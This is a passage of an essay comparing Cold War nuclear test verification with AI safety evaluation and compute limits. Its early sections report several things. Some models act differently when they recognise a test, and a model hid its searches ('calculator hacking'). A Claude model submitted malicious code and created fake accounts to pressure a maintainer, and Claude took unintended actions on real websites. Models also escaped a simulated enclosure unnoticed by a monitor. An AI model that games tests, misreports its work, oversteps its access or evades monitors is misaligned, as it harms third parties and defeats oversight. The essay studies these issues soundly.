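| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 million |

Even these larger numbers of tests are too low if the model recognizes some kinds of test more easily than others, and no number is enough if it recognizes every test. A scenario designed to elicit seriously harmful behavior may look more like a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet does. The tenth of tests that the model doesn't recognize would then be mostly mild cases, and running more of those would reveal little about its behavior in dangerous ones.

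### Measuring evaluation awareness

In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to a safety claim when a model can tell it is being tested. In one of their examples, a model schemes in 5 percent of its tests, and a developer claims that the rate in use will be no higher than 10 percent. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when it thinks it is being tested, the rate in use is 25 percent and the claim is false. They also proved that an average over test-like and ordinary situations cannot reveal such a gap, so an evaluator has to measure the two separately. For example, a model that misbehaves half the time in both gets the same average as one that always misbehaves in ordinary use and never in tests.

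The example matters because models may behave differently when they notice a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research that suggest they do. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and less often when they introduced such reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to measure and reduce the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as the evaluator and wrote the user messages and tool responses. The team built the setting to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

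Reviewers found no confirmed sabotage. But across the scenarios, a prerelease version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 17.1 percent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 percent. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but this is weak evidence that it was unaware of being tested, because the team could not read its reasoning.

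Souly and colleagues then asked the models directly which of two transcripts came from a test. The models could hardly tell simulations of ordinary programming work from the institute's own use of Claude Code, and the best model was right 62 percent of the time. They recognized the sabotage scenarios as tests much more reliably, often because the stakes were so high.

The team concluded that it had mostly removed signs of a test from the surroundings, such as unconvincing tools, but not from the task itself. A model that has never guarded a company's safety research has some reason to suspect a test when it is given that job. If real work of this kind would make the model equally suspicious, the test could still predict its behavior. The prediction fails if the model can tell the real job from the imitation, or if it gets used to the real job and stops suspecting a test.

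In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated tests more convincing. At each turn, their system drafted several next steps for the simulation, asked a copy of the model under test how to make them more lifelike, and kept the most convincing one. They then showed the model a finished test beside a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model could not tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time.

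| Model | Chose the ordinary test as more realistic | Chose the improved test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models remained far from 50 percent. The improved tests also used roughly as much computing as an ordinary test extended from 30 turns to 235, and they drifted further from the scenario the evaluators had asked for. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used the same amount of computing on longer ordinary tests, they found more worrying behavior. Since current models rarely seem to game their evaluations, they recommended the longer tests for finding as much misbehavior as possible, and the realistic tests for evaluators who fear that a model is gaming them.

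A test can also mislead by using the wrong setting, whether or not the model identifies it as a test. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, gave six models harmless-sounding instructions in scenes that contained a hidden danger, such as an order to put away a knife when the only free space was a child's toy box. The models chose the dangerous action in 14 percent of cases when asked in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47 percent when they controlled a simulated robot arm. Three models with published weights accounted for the increase, and the other three showed no measurable change. Alt also had to disguise the tests by starting with one or two routine jobs, because models that met the danger immediately often identified the scene as a likely test.

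### Simulating a release with old conversations

OpenAI's researchers have tried a different approach, which is to build the test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the procedure:

1. Take a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model and remove everything that could identify the users.
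2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and count how often each known kind occurs.
5. After the release, make the same count in real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

The team used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To measure evaluation awareness, it asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test or from real use. These copies labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. The team also searched the model's reasoning for mentions of being in a safety test and for mentions of grading or oversight. On all three measures, the rate in simulated releases was within 2.6 times the rate in real use.

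The number of tests an evaluator needs depends heavily on which of these measures is used. In conventional safety tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly about being in a test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases. If it recognized only those tests, an evaluator trying to establish a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 would need at most about 41,000 tests, compared with 30,000 if it recognized none. If it recognized 98.9 percent of tests, the evaluator would need about 2.7 million. The true figure is probably in between, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it, and can also fail to notice one that it would spot if asked.

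The simulated releases had mixed success as forecasts. When the real rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, they correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. But for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, which they may be able to fix.

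The 3/*p* rule still applies to this method. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it even once would be less than 10 percent. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use an ability that earlier models lacked.

Outside assessors do not normally have access to a company's private conversations, so the team tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the team used OpenAI's own recent data. Public data can therefore replace private data for rough estimates about chatbots, but nobody has shown that it works for agents that use tools over long tasks.

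### The danger of realistic tests

A fully realistic test of SDI would have required nuclear explosions in space, which a 1963 treaty prohibited. Realistic tests of AI agents can be dangerous too. An agent with access to real websites and people has fewer clues that it is being tested, but it can do real harm if it misbehaves.

In July 2026, AISI tested how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, and gave them internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute's own account, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted.

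When the researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell whether they had better judgment or were more suspicious of being tested.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then tightened control of internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments. By October 1 it had resumed most of its evaluations. Eight days later, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government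 agencies. The company described the effects as minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

These precautions are sensible, but they can make the tests less realistic. Finding a few imitation websites instead of the expected open internet gives a model new evidence that it is being tested. Unless the imitation is very good, the evaluator has to choose between a safer test and a more informative one.

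Williams and colleagues argued that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test was meant to predict, so they had another model simulate the responses of real tools. They tried this with records of OpenAI employees using Codex, the company's programming assistant, and had a third model pick the real record from each pair. At first it mistook the simulation for the real record only 11.6 percent of the time. The team then gave the simulating model more information, including the original conversation, a copy of the code as it had been at the time, and examples of past responses. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

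This result is promising for programming, where a developer can save a copy of nearly everything the agent would see. The method still relied on some real systems, because some of the extra material included read-only access to network services. It would be much harder to imitate weeks of dealing with people who remember what the agent told them and change their plans as a result.

### Release in stages and monitoring in use

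Unlike SDIO, AI developers can also release a model to a small group, observe it, and withdraw it if something goes wrong, much as telephone engineers could put an old switch back. If a service handles a million conversations a day and gives a new model 1 percent of them, the model will have 30,000 real conversations in three days. If nobody finds a failure, that is enough to support the claim that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

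The developer still has to notice the failures. If its methods detect only half of them, it needs twice as many conversations, or six days. Early users may also differ from later ones, and a criminal may wait for the full release. Above all, the approach works only for harms that a company can survive and correct. A developer can use it to learn how often a model gives bad medical advice, but it is far too dangerous a way to learn whether the model will help someone start an epidemic. It also doesn't protect against what models do before their release, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

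Observing an AI system in use depends on what AISI calls monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers often use one model to review a second model's actions and written reasoning, so that they can stop the second model before it does harm, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI has tracked monitorability in its tests of models before release. In its December 2 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) concluded that many of the conditions that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

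*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reported some figures from an experiment that measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the study could solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. The more a model can work out silently, the less a reader can learn from its written reasoning. Recent models were also better at leaving out particular thoughts when the researchers told them to, although they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The researchers did not measure how often models leave out thoughts without being told to.

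In another experiment, researchers told models to break out of a simulated enclosure while a monitor checked their actions but could not see their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15 percent. A newer model, which the institute identified only by a code name, did so in 32 percent, so the rate has not risen with every new model.

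The 45 percent figure leaves out the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in roughly one run in six. The figure also comes from a prerelease version with its safeguards turned off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself. A developer that plans to rely on a staged release therefore has to test its monitors again with each new model, because a failure rate measured with last year's monitor may include only the failures that last year's models could not hide.

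## Checking agreed limits from a distance

In its 1988 study of nuclear test treaties, the Office of Technology Assessment judged whether the United States could tell if the Soviet Union was keeping to an agreed limit. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited both countries' underground tests to 150 kilotons, over ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Senate had not approved the treaty, but both governments said they would abide by it. American analysts had to rely mainly on seismometers, which record ground vibrations, and many of these were thousands of kilometers from the Soviet test sites.

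### Detecting and identifying an explosion

An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. To detect one, analysts had to pick out its waves from vibrations caused by wind, the ocean and traffic, which was rarely difficult. In July 1985 a group of seismometers in Norway recorded a Soviet test of only a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometers away, with a signal about 30 times stronger than the noise.

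Analysts then had to work out what caused the waves. They could classify more than 90 percent of seismic events in the Soviet Union as earthquakes simply because they were too deep or in an implausible place for a nuclear test. For the rest, they looked at the types of wave. An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outward almost equally in all directions and produces mostly compression waves (P waves). In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other and produce mostly shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. No single method was completely reliable, so analysts used several together.

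Quarry blasts were harder to rule out because they are explosions too. Mining companies usually fire large charges in a series, about 0.2 seconds apart, which can leave a recognizable pattern. But a blast without this pattern could still be an ordinary industrial one.

Analysts also had to consider deliberate concealment, such as hiding a test behind an earthquake. The Soviet Union once set off an explosion of about half a kiloton roughly a minute after a large earthquake, and the earthquake hid it on an ordinary recording. The explosion stood out clearly when analysts kept only the higher frequencies.

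A more promising trick was to set off the bomb in a large underground cavity, which could make the signal up to 70 times smaller at low frequencies. OTA concluded that nobody could secretly build a cavity big and strong enough to muffle a test of more than 10 kilotons. To monitor smaller tests, the United States would need seismometers inside the Soviet Union and treaty rules on large industrial explosions. Most experts thought these measures would make a limit of about 5 kilotons practical, although individual estimates ranged from 1 to 10.

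### From magnitude to yield

At 150 kilotons, detection and identification were easy. The dispute was over yield, the energy an explosion releases. Seismologists first calculate a magnitude, *m*, from the size of the recorded waves, with a correction for distance. They convert it to a yield, *Y*, in kilotons with a formula of this form:

*m* = *a* + *b* log *Y*

The constants *a* and *b* come from explosions of known yield. These were mostly American tests in Nevada, with some French ones, because the Soviet Union had announced the yields of only a few of its own tests.

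Nevada was a poor model for the main Soviet test site in eastern Kazakhstan. The rock deep below Nevada is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a P wave's energy. The rock below the Kazakhstan site is old and cold, and transmits P waves well. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore produces a larger magnitude at distant stations than an identical one in Nevada, so an analyst who uses the Nevada formula without a correction will overestimate its yield.

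The difference was about 0.3 to 0.4 units of magnitude. The constants the US government used were secret, but suppose *b* is 0.8 and the difference is 0.35. The uncorrected formula then overestimates the yield by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, so a 150-kiloton test looks like a test of about 410 kilotons.

Too large a correction would instead make tests look smaller than they were. With the same value of *b*, subtracting 0.1 too much would make a 200-kiloton test look like a 150-kiloton one. The Soviet Union could have exploited such an error if it had known about it.

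For this reason, the correction was politically sensitive. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* complained that the Carter administration had introduced it in 1977 instead of confronting the Soviet Union, and that it made tests that had looked like 300 kilotons appear smaller. The timing could have made anyone suspicious, but the physical evidence for a correction did not depend on trusting the Soviet Union. Measurements of heat flow, electrical conductivity and wave speeds all indicated hot rock under the western United States, and government scientific panels repeatedly recommended a larger correction.

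### A reading of 300 kilotons

Even with the right correction, measurements vary. Officials commonly described American estimates of Soviet yields as accurate to within a factor of two. By convention, this meant that the true yield would lie between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100.

If the Soviet Union tested a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons and the errors were purely random, the analyst's estimate would usually fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and it would be above 150 about half the time. A reading of 200 or even 300 kilotons therefore does not by itself show a violation. OTA calculated that 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons would have a 92 percent chance of producing at least one reading of 225 or more.

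The range depends on the accuracy of the method and on how much confidence the analyst wants:

| Uncertainty | Range for 95 percent confidence | Range for 50 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 75–300 kilotons | 118–191 kilotons |
| Factor of 1.5 | 100–225 kilotons | 130–173 kilotons |
| Factor of 1.3 | 115–195 kilotons | 138–164 kilotons |

A country that cheats cannot count on the full range of measurement uncertainty to hide it. In early 1987 Robert Barker, a Defense Department official, told two Senate committees that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. OTA called such statements misleading. The chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less was under 1 in 40, and the chance of this happening three times in a row was about 1 in 64,000. Each measurement was also as likely to be too high as too low.

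Analysts could also reduce random error by combining independent methods. If three methods each have an uncertainty of a factor of two, their average has an uncertainty of a factor of about 1.5 (2^(1/√3)). But averaging does not remove an error that shifts every measurement in the same direction, such as a wrong correction for Kazakhstan's geology.

OTA's remedy was for the two countries to calibrate the formula with explosions of independently measured yield at each test site. OTA expected this to reduce the uncertainty for Soviet tests to a factor of about 1.3, as low as for tests in Nevada. The treaty's own provisions for exchanging data were weaker because they included no independent check on the yields each country reported.

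Private scientists were already helping. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near both countries' main test sites. One of the Soviet stations clearly recorded a chemical explosion of a hundredth of a kiloton from 255 kilometers away.

### The charge of Soviet violations

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the 150-kiloton limit. OTA disagreed. Depending on the method, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet explosions since 1974 had estimated yields above 150 kilotons. But when analysts applied the same method to American tests, about as many appeared to exceed the limit. All the estimates were within the range OTA would expect if both countries were observing the limit.

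The largest Soviet tests showed the same thing. OTA reprinted calculations by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six biggest explosions in eastern Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. P waves alone gave yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging about 153. Adding surface waves where they were available lowered the average to about 150. Sykes was on the study's advisory panel, but statistical work at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory also found that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit.

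Critics based a second argument on the pattern of tests. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan became noticeably bigger about two years after the two countries signed the treaty. Critics reasoned that if the Soviet Union had been testing at the limit before then, it must have been exceeding it afterward. OTA noted other possible explanations, including that the Soviet Union had moved its bigger tests there from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. It also pointed out that Soviet leaders had offered to let Americans calibrate the Kazakhstan site, which would have made past violations easier to prove.

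Evernden and Marsh (1987) had gone further in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, calling claims of Soviet cheating incorrect and blaming them on a failure to account for the differences between the test sites. The seismic evidence could not rule out an occasional small violation, but it gave little support to a charge of repeated large ones. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification protocols in June 1990 for this treaty and a related one on peaceful nuclear explosions.

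### How much verification is enough

OTA did not think science alone could establish whether a treaty was verifiable. Seismologists could estimate the chance of missing a violation, but Congress and the president had to decide how much risk to accept in return for the treaty's benefits.

OTA imagined a treaty that kept each country on its own side of a frozen river, and compared the ability to catch cheating to thin ice. The ice need not be very thin if the water is deep and there is nothing valuable on the other side, but only very thin ice will stop someone from crossing shallow water for a great reward.

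The size of the limit also matters. If estimates of a test's yield can be off by a factor of two, a test that appears to meet a 100-kiloton limit might be 200 kilotons, while one that appears to meet a 1-kiloton limit might be 2. The extra kiloton would probably be worth much less to a cheater than the extra 100. OTA even thought a country could reasonably accept a complete test ban, although some very small tests would go undetected, if it valued the ban more than it feared those tests.

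In 1974 the US government considered accuracy to within a factor of two adequate. By the late 1980s it wanted a factor of 1.3, which was the stated accuracy of CORRTEX, a method the administration favored. CORRTEX measures how quickly a bomb's shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby. OTA objected to choosing a standard to suit a particular instrument, and noted that calibrated seismometers could be about as accurate without requiring foreign staff at every large test.

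Limits on weapons that a country can store out of sight are harder to check. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Anti-Satellite Weapons, Countermeasures, and Arms Control* (1985) compared several possible agreements, including a ban on possessing anti-satellite weapons and a ban on testing them in space. A ban on possession would cover more, but an interceptor in a warehouse gives off no signal. A test against an object in orbit is much easier to observe, and a country that couldn't test its weapons would have less confidence in them.

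### Estimating how much computing an AI model used

AI regulation also has a numerical limit. Laws such as California's SB 53 apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. AI companies usually keep secret how many operations they used, so outsiders have to estimate the number.

One method estimates the computation used in a training run from the hardware. An estimator multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 8 × 10²⁵ operations. Twice as many chips would bring the total above the legal threshold.

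Another method estimates the computation used in training from the model's size and the amount of training text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter, or adjustable number, for each token of text. In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, the estimator counts only the active ones. Companies rarely publish parameter or token counts, so outsiders infer them from clues such as the model's price and speed.

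These estimates can be far off. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. In reply, another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, revised his own guess about Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models. The rule of six operations shows how much difference his new assumptions make:

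| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Total tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Training operations | 3.0 × 10²⁶ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Neither assumption changed by more than a factor of two, but the total fell by a factor of four, to below the threshold. Both sets of figures are one commenter's guesses, and he thought some of Anthropic's larger models had probably used more than 10²⁶ operations.

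The mistake resembles the one about Soviet yields. Estimators took assumptions that seemed reasonable for the industry and applied them to a company that may train its models unusually efficiently. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believed it was more efficient than its competitors, though it could not see their data. Anthropic's disclosure helps outsiders adjust their estimates, but nobody outside the company has checked it, and the data exchange in the 1974 treaty had the same weakness.

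Financial information is not precise enough to fill the gap. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI put the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total covers the whole company, including the cost of serving customers, so it does not show how much went into any one model.

### What an AI agreement would measure

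Recent proposals would give auditors access to the companies' own records. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all its computing work in GPU-hours, the time its AI chips spend on each job. Entries would give the type of work and, depending on the job, details such as the model and data. Independent auditors would check the log, and the company would publish the share of its compute that went to each purpose.

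The companies would then shift compute away from research that makes AI more capable. In one illustration, the share of compute spent on this research falls from 66 to 20 percent, while serving customers takes 51 percent. In a post, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion," in which AI rapidly improves itself.

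Dean and Larsen accept that their basic accounting method would not withstand determined cheating. With additional measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company that reported using 15 percent, the limit, could be using 21 percent, or 1.4 times the limit. Seismologists expected similar accuracy when estimating the yields of Soviet tests. But much of their error was random and as likely to expose a cheater as to help one, while a company that hides work in its logs can make the error favor itself.

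Auditors would also have to decide what each job was for. A single experiment might make a model both safer and more capable. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary between capabilities activities and other work is too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather restrict some harmless work than let companies relabel research that speeds up AI progress. A treaty limiting nuclear tests to 150 kilotons needed no such rule, because a test's yield doesn't depend on its purpose.

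OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit based on a model's performance instead. During pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its average error is called its loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until they could understand and monitor their models better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR who considered this a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from more efficient training.

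Loss has problems too. Kaplan noted that it does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) added that companies could manipulate it. For example, a developer could probably build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z appeared, so its loss would make it look less capable than it was.

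### Why compute is a weaker measure than yield

Yield was also an imperfect measure of danger. OTA observed that the test limits had not stopped either country from developing new types of warhead. But yield is closely related to a bomb's destructive power, and that relationship is stable from year to year. Compute is only one input to a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount.

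Nesov guessed that training methods introduced in 2026 had about the same effect as tripling compute. If so, a developer that once needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations to build a model could now build an equally capable one with 10²⁶. The new model would be just as dangerous, but it would be right at the threshold. A developer can also add abilities without much more training compute by training a small model on a larger one's answers or giving a finished model better tools.

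Regulators can respond by lowering the threshold. IT之家 reports that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations since June 2026, and that McCandlish said relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also wanted regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

A lower limit is harder to monitor, as OTA found with small nuclear tests. At the speed in the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 H100 chips for 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only about 3,200 chips for the same period, and many more organizations have that many. An inspector would have more sites to watch and more legitimate work to distinguish from a secret training run.

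Limits on AI training are also harder to check from a distance than limits on nuclear testing. Seismic waves from a nuclear explosion reach Norway whether or not the testing country cooperates. Satellites can photograph a large data center, and its power supply gives some idea of how much computing it can do, but neither shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. To find that out, an inspector needs access to the machines or to records that the company cannot easily falsify.

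Compute is still useful for deciding whom to inspect, because chips can be counted and a developer can estimate a training run's size before it begins. A law that uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only to select companies for closer scrutiny can tolerate some error, especially if regulators can add companies below the threshold. An agreement that treated every model below it as safe would leave out some of the most capable models of 2026.

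## Clearance, redaction and the right to publish

In June 1984, about six weeks after OTA released Ashton Carter's paper on space weapons, the Defense Department asked OTA to withdraw it. OTA kept the paper in print. By then, critics were disputing Carter's physics and also saying that he had revealed secrets, that OTA had hired a biased author, and that nobody outside OTA had properly approved the paper.

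### How Carter's paper came out

In early 1983, OTA expected Congress to ask about missile defense soon, so it hired Carter before any committee had requested a study. Most of the detail about what followed comes from Warner, who was writing for the Heritage Foundation and wanted Congress to rein in OTA. Carter's preface confirms the outline. Senators Larry Pressler and Paul Tsongas of the Foreign Relations Committee asked for the paper after he had begun work, and on March 22, 1984, OTA's board ordered a full assessment that would build on the paper.

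OTA issued the work as a background paper. The board had to approve formal assessments, which cost $500,000 on average, but not background papers. OTA's director, John Gibbons, could also spend up to $30,000 on a preliminary study without asking the board, and Carter's paper cost $29,700. Warner gives no evidence that this was an effort to avoid the board's scrutiny, although it looks that way, and a director with a $30,000 limit has an ordinary reason to commission work that costs just under it.

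The security review was informal. Congressional staff who wanted to publish material based on secret files usually sent a draft to the agency concerned and asked it to mark what had to be removed. Carter and Peter Sharfman, his program manager at OTA, instead gave a copy of the paper to a senior official in the Army's missile defense office and asked how accurate and sensitive it was. On April 10 the official told them that it contained sensitive material controlled by the Energy Department and the Pentagon's SDI office. According to Warner, they never asked the SDI office to clear the paper and apparently never consulted the Energy Department.

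Board members received the paper on Monday, April 23, and Pressler released it the next day, although the board usually had at least three days to review such documents. On Wednesday Gibbons read long passages from it to the Foreign Relations Committee and appeared to agree with Carter's verdict on near-perfect defense. Carter's preface explained that a background paper was not a full assessment. After Gibbons testified, though, many people understandably took the paper for OTA's official position, and Warner's complaint about this is fair.

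### The request to withdraw it

Within a week, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger used a speech on May 1 to rebut OTA's criticism (Reuters 1984). On May 16, the columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak attacked OTA in the *Washington Post* over its handling of secrets and compared it to a rogue elephant. A file containing the column and the CIA's *Requests from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for Briefing and Publications* (1984) shows that the CIA wrote to the Senate Intelligence Committee about the column, and that the committee's chief counsel declined to advise the CIA informally. The accusation was circulating in Washington months before Warner repeated it, though the file does not establish that it was true.

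On June 4, according to Warner, Deputy Defense Secretary William Taft asked Gibbons to withdraw the paper because of its "numerous errors" and "false conclusions." Warner says Taft relied on critiques from an SDI study team, the Los Alamos laboratory, and the physicists Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz. But the physicists' letter that Warner cites is from June 11 and the study team's document is from July, both later than Taft's request, so Taft must have seen earlier versions or relied on something else.

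Jastrow set out the technical case in *Commentary* that December, in an article now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Strategic Defense Initiative II (6 of 6)* (2025). He thought Carter's figure of 160 laser satellites was nearly twice the correct number, which computer studies at Livermore had put at 90. His more serious objection was to Carter's calculation that if the Soviet Union doubled its missiles, the United States would need twice as many satellites. Physicists at Los Alamos found that with better-placed orbits, the number of satellites would grow roughly with the square root of the number of missiles, so a fourfold increase in missiles would require only twice as many satellites.

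This mattered because Carter's comparison of costs depended partly on how fast the satellite fleet would have to grow. But Jastrow overstated the advantage. He imagined 100 satellites that could destroy 80 percent of the Soviet Union's 1,400 missiles, and wrote that Soviet leaders would need more than 5,000 extra missiles to get as many through as they could with no defense. That is correct only if the same 100 satellites could also destroy 80 percent of the larger attack. If they could destroy no more than the original 1,120 missiles, 1,120 extra ones would be enough. The square-root rule also did not address Carter's point that the Soviet Union could attack the satellites.

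Gibbons sent the paper and the Defense Department's critiques to three outside reviewers: Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for research that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force lieutenant general; and William Perry, a former undersecretary of defense. All three praised the paper and told Gibbons by telephone that he should not withdraw it. Warner, who cites a July 13 letter from Gibbons to the board, dismissed the three as opponents of missile defense, but gave evidence only for Townes, who had publicly opposed SDI. Warner did not mention that Carter had thanked Kent for help with the paper, which would have been a better objection to Kent.

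The reviewers' experience made it hard to argue that no competent expert would defend Carter's work. However, Gibbons had chosen them, and because they replied by telephone, outsiders could not read their reasons or find out what they thought of the Los Alamos calculation. They were also answering only whether the paper should be withdrawn, and a paper can contain a significant error without deserving withdrawal, since the publisher can correct it.

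### The charges of leaking and bias

A Livermore scientist had alleged that Carter revealed secrets, and several officials tried to find out whether he had. A Defense Department inquiry found that the Army's missile defense office had given Carter and Sharfman advice, but that nobody at the Pentagon was "deliberately culpable." Senator James McClure led a group that asked the FBI to investigate OTA. The FBI replied that it needed a request from OTA's board or one of the agencies involved, and that the question was moot because OTA had released the material at the request of senators. Warner reported that the Pentagon was reluctant to make such a request. It would have had to identify the sensitive passages in public and admit that its own offices had coordinated poorly. Senator Orrin Hatch, a member of OTA's board, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to look into the matter, which the committee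 was still considering in November.

Such a charge is hard to settle in public, because the agency cannot prove the leak without confirming the secret, and the author cannot refute it without knowing which passage is in dispute. Carter and Sharfman's handling of the draft is easier to judge. If Warner's account of the April meeting is right, an Army official had warned them that the paper touched on other offices' secrets, and they should have asked those offices before publishing. Even if every sentence was harmless, nobody with the authority to decide that had done so.

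As evidence of bias, Warner noted that Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defense for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed SDI. Warner also counted at least nine public critics of SDI and one clear supporter at OTA's January 1984 workshop on arms control in space. He estimated that opponents outnumbered sympathizers four to one on the panel for OTA's next missile defense study. The study's project director, Thomas Karas, had written a book arguing that laser weapons in space would not protect Americans from nuclear war.

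These counts depend on how Warner classified people. But he also reported that OTA's advisory council was dissatisfied with the paper and told Gibbons not to publish anything similarly flawed. OTA's spokeswoman said the agency would be doubly careful with controversial subjects, and OTA began drafting a standard procedure with the Pentagon for clearing any future document that used sensitive defense information.

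### Formal review and lost access

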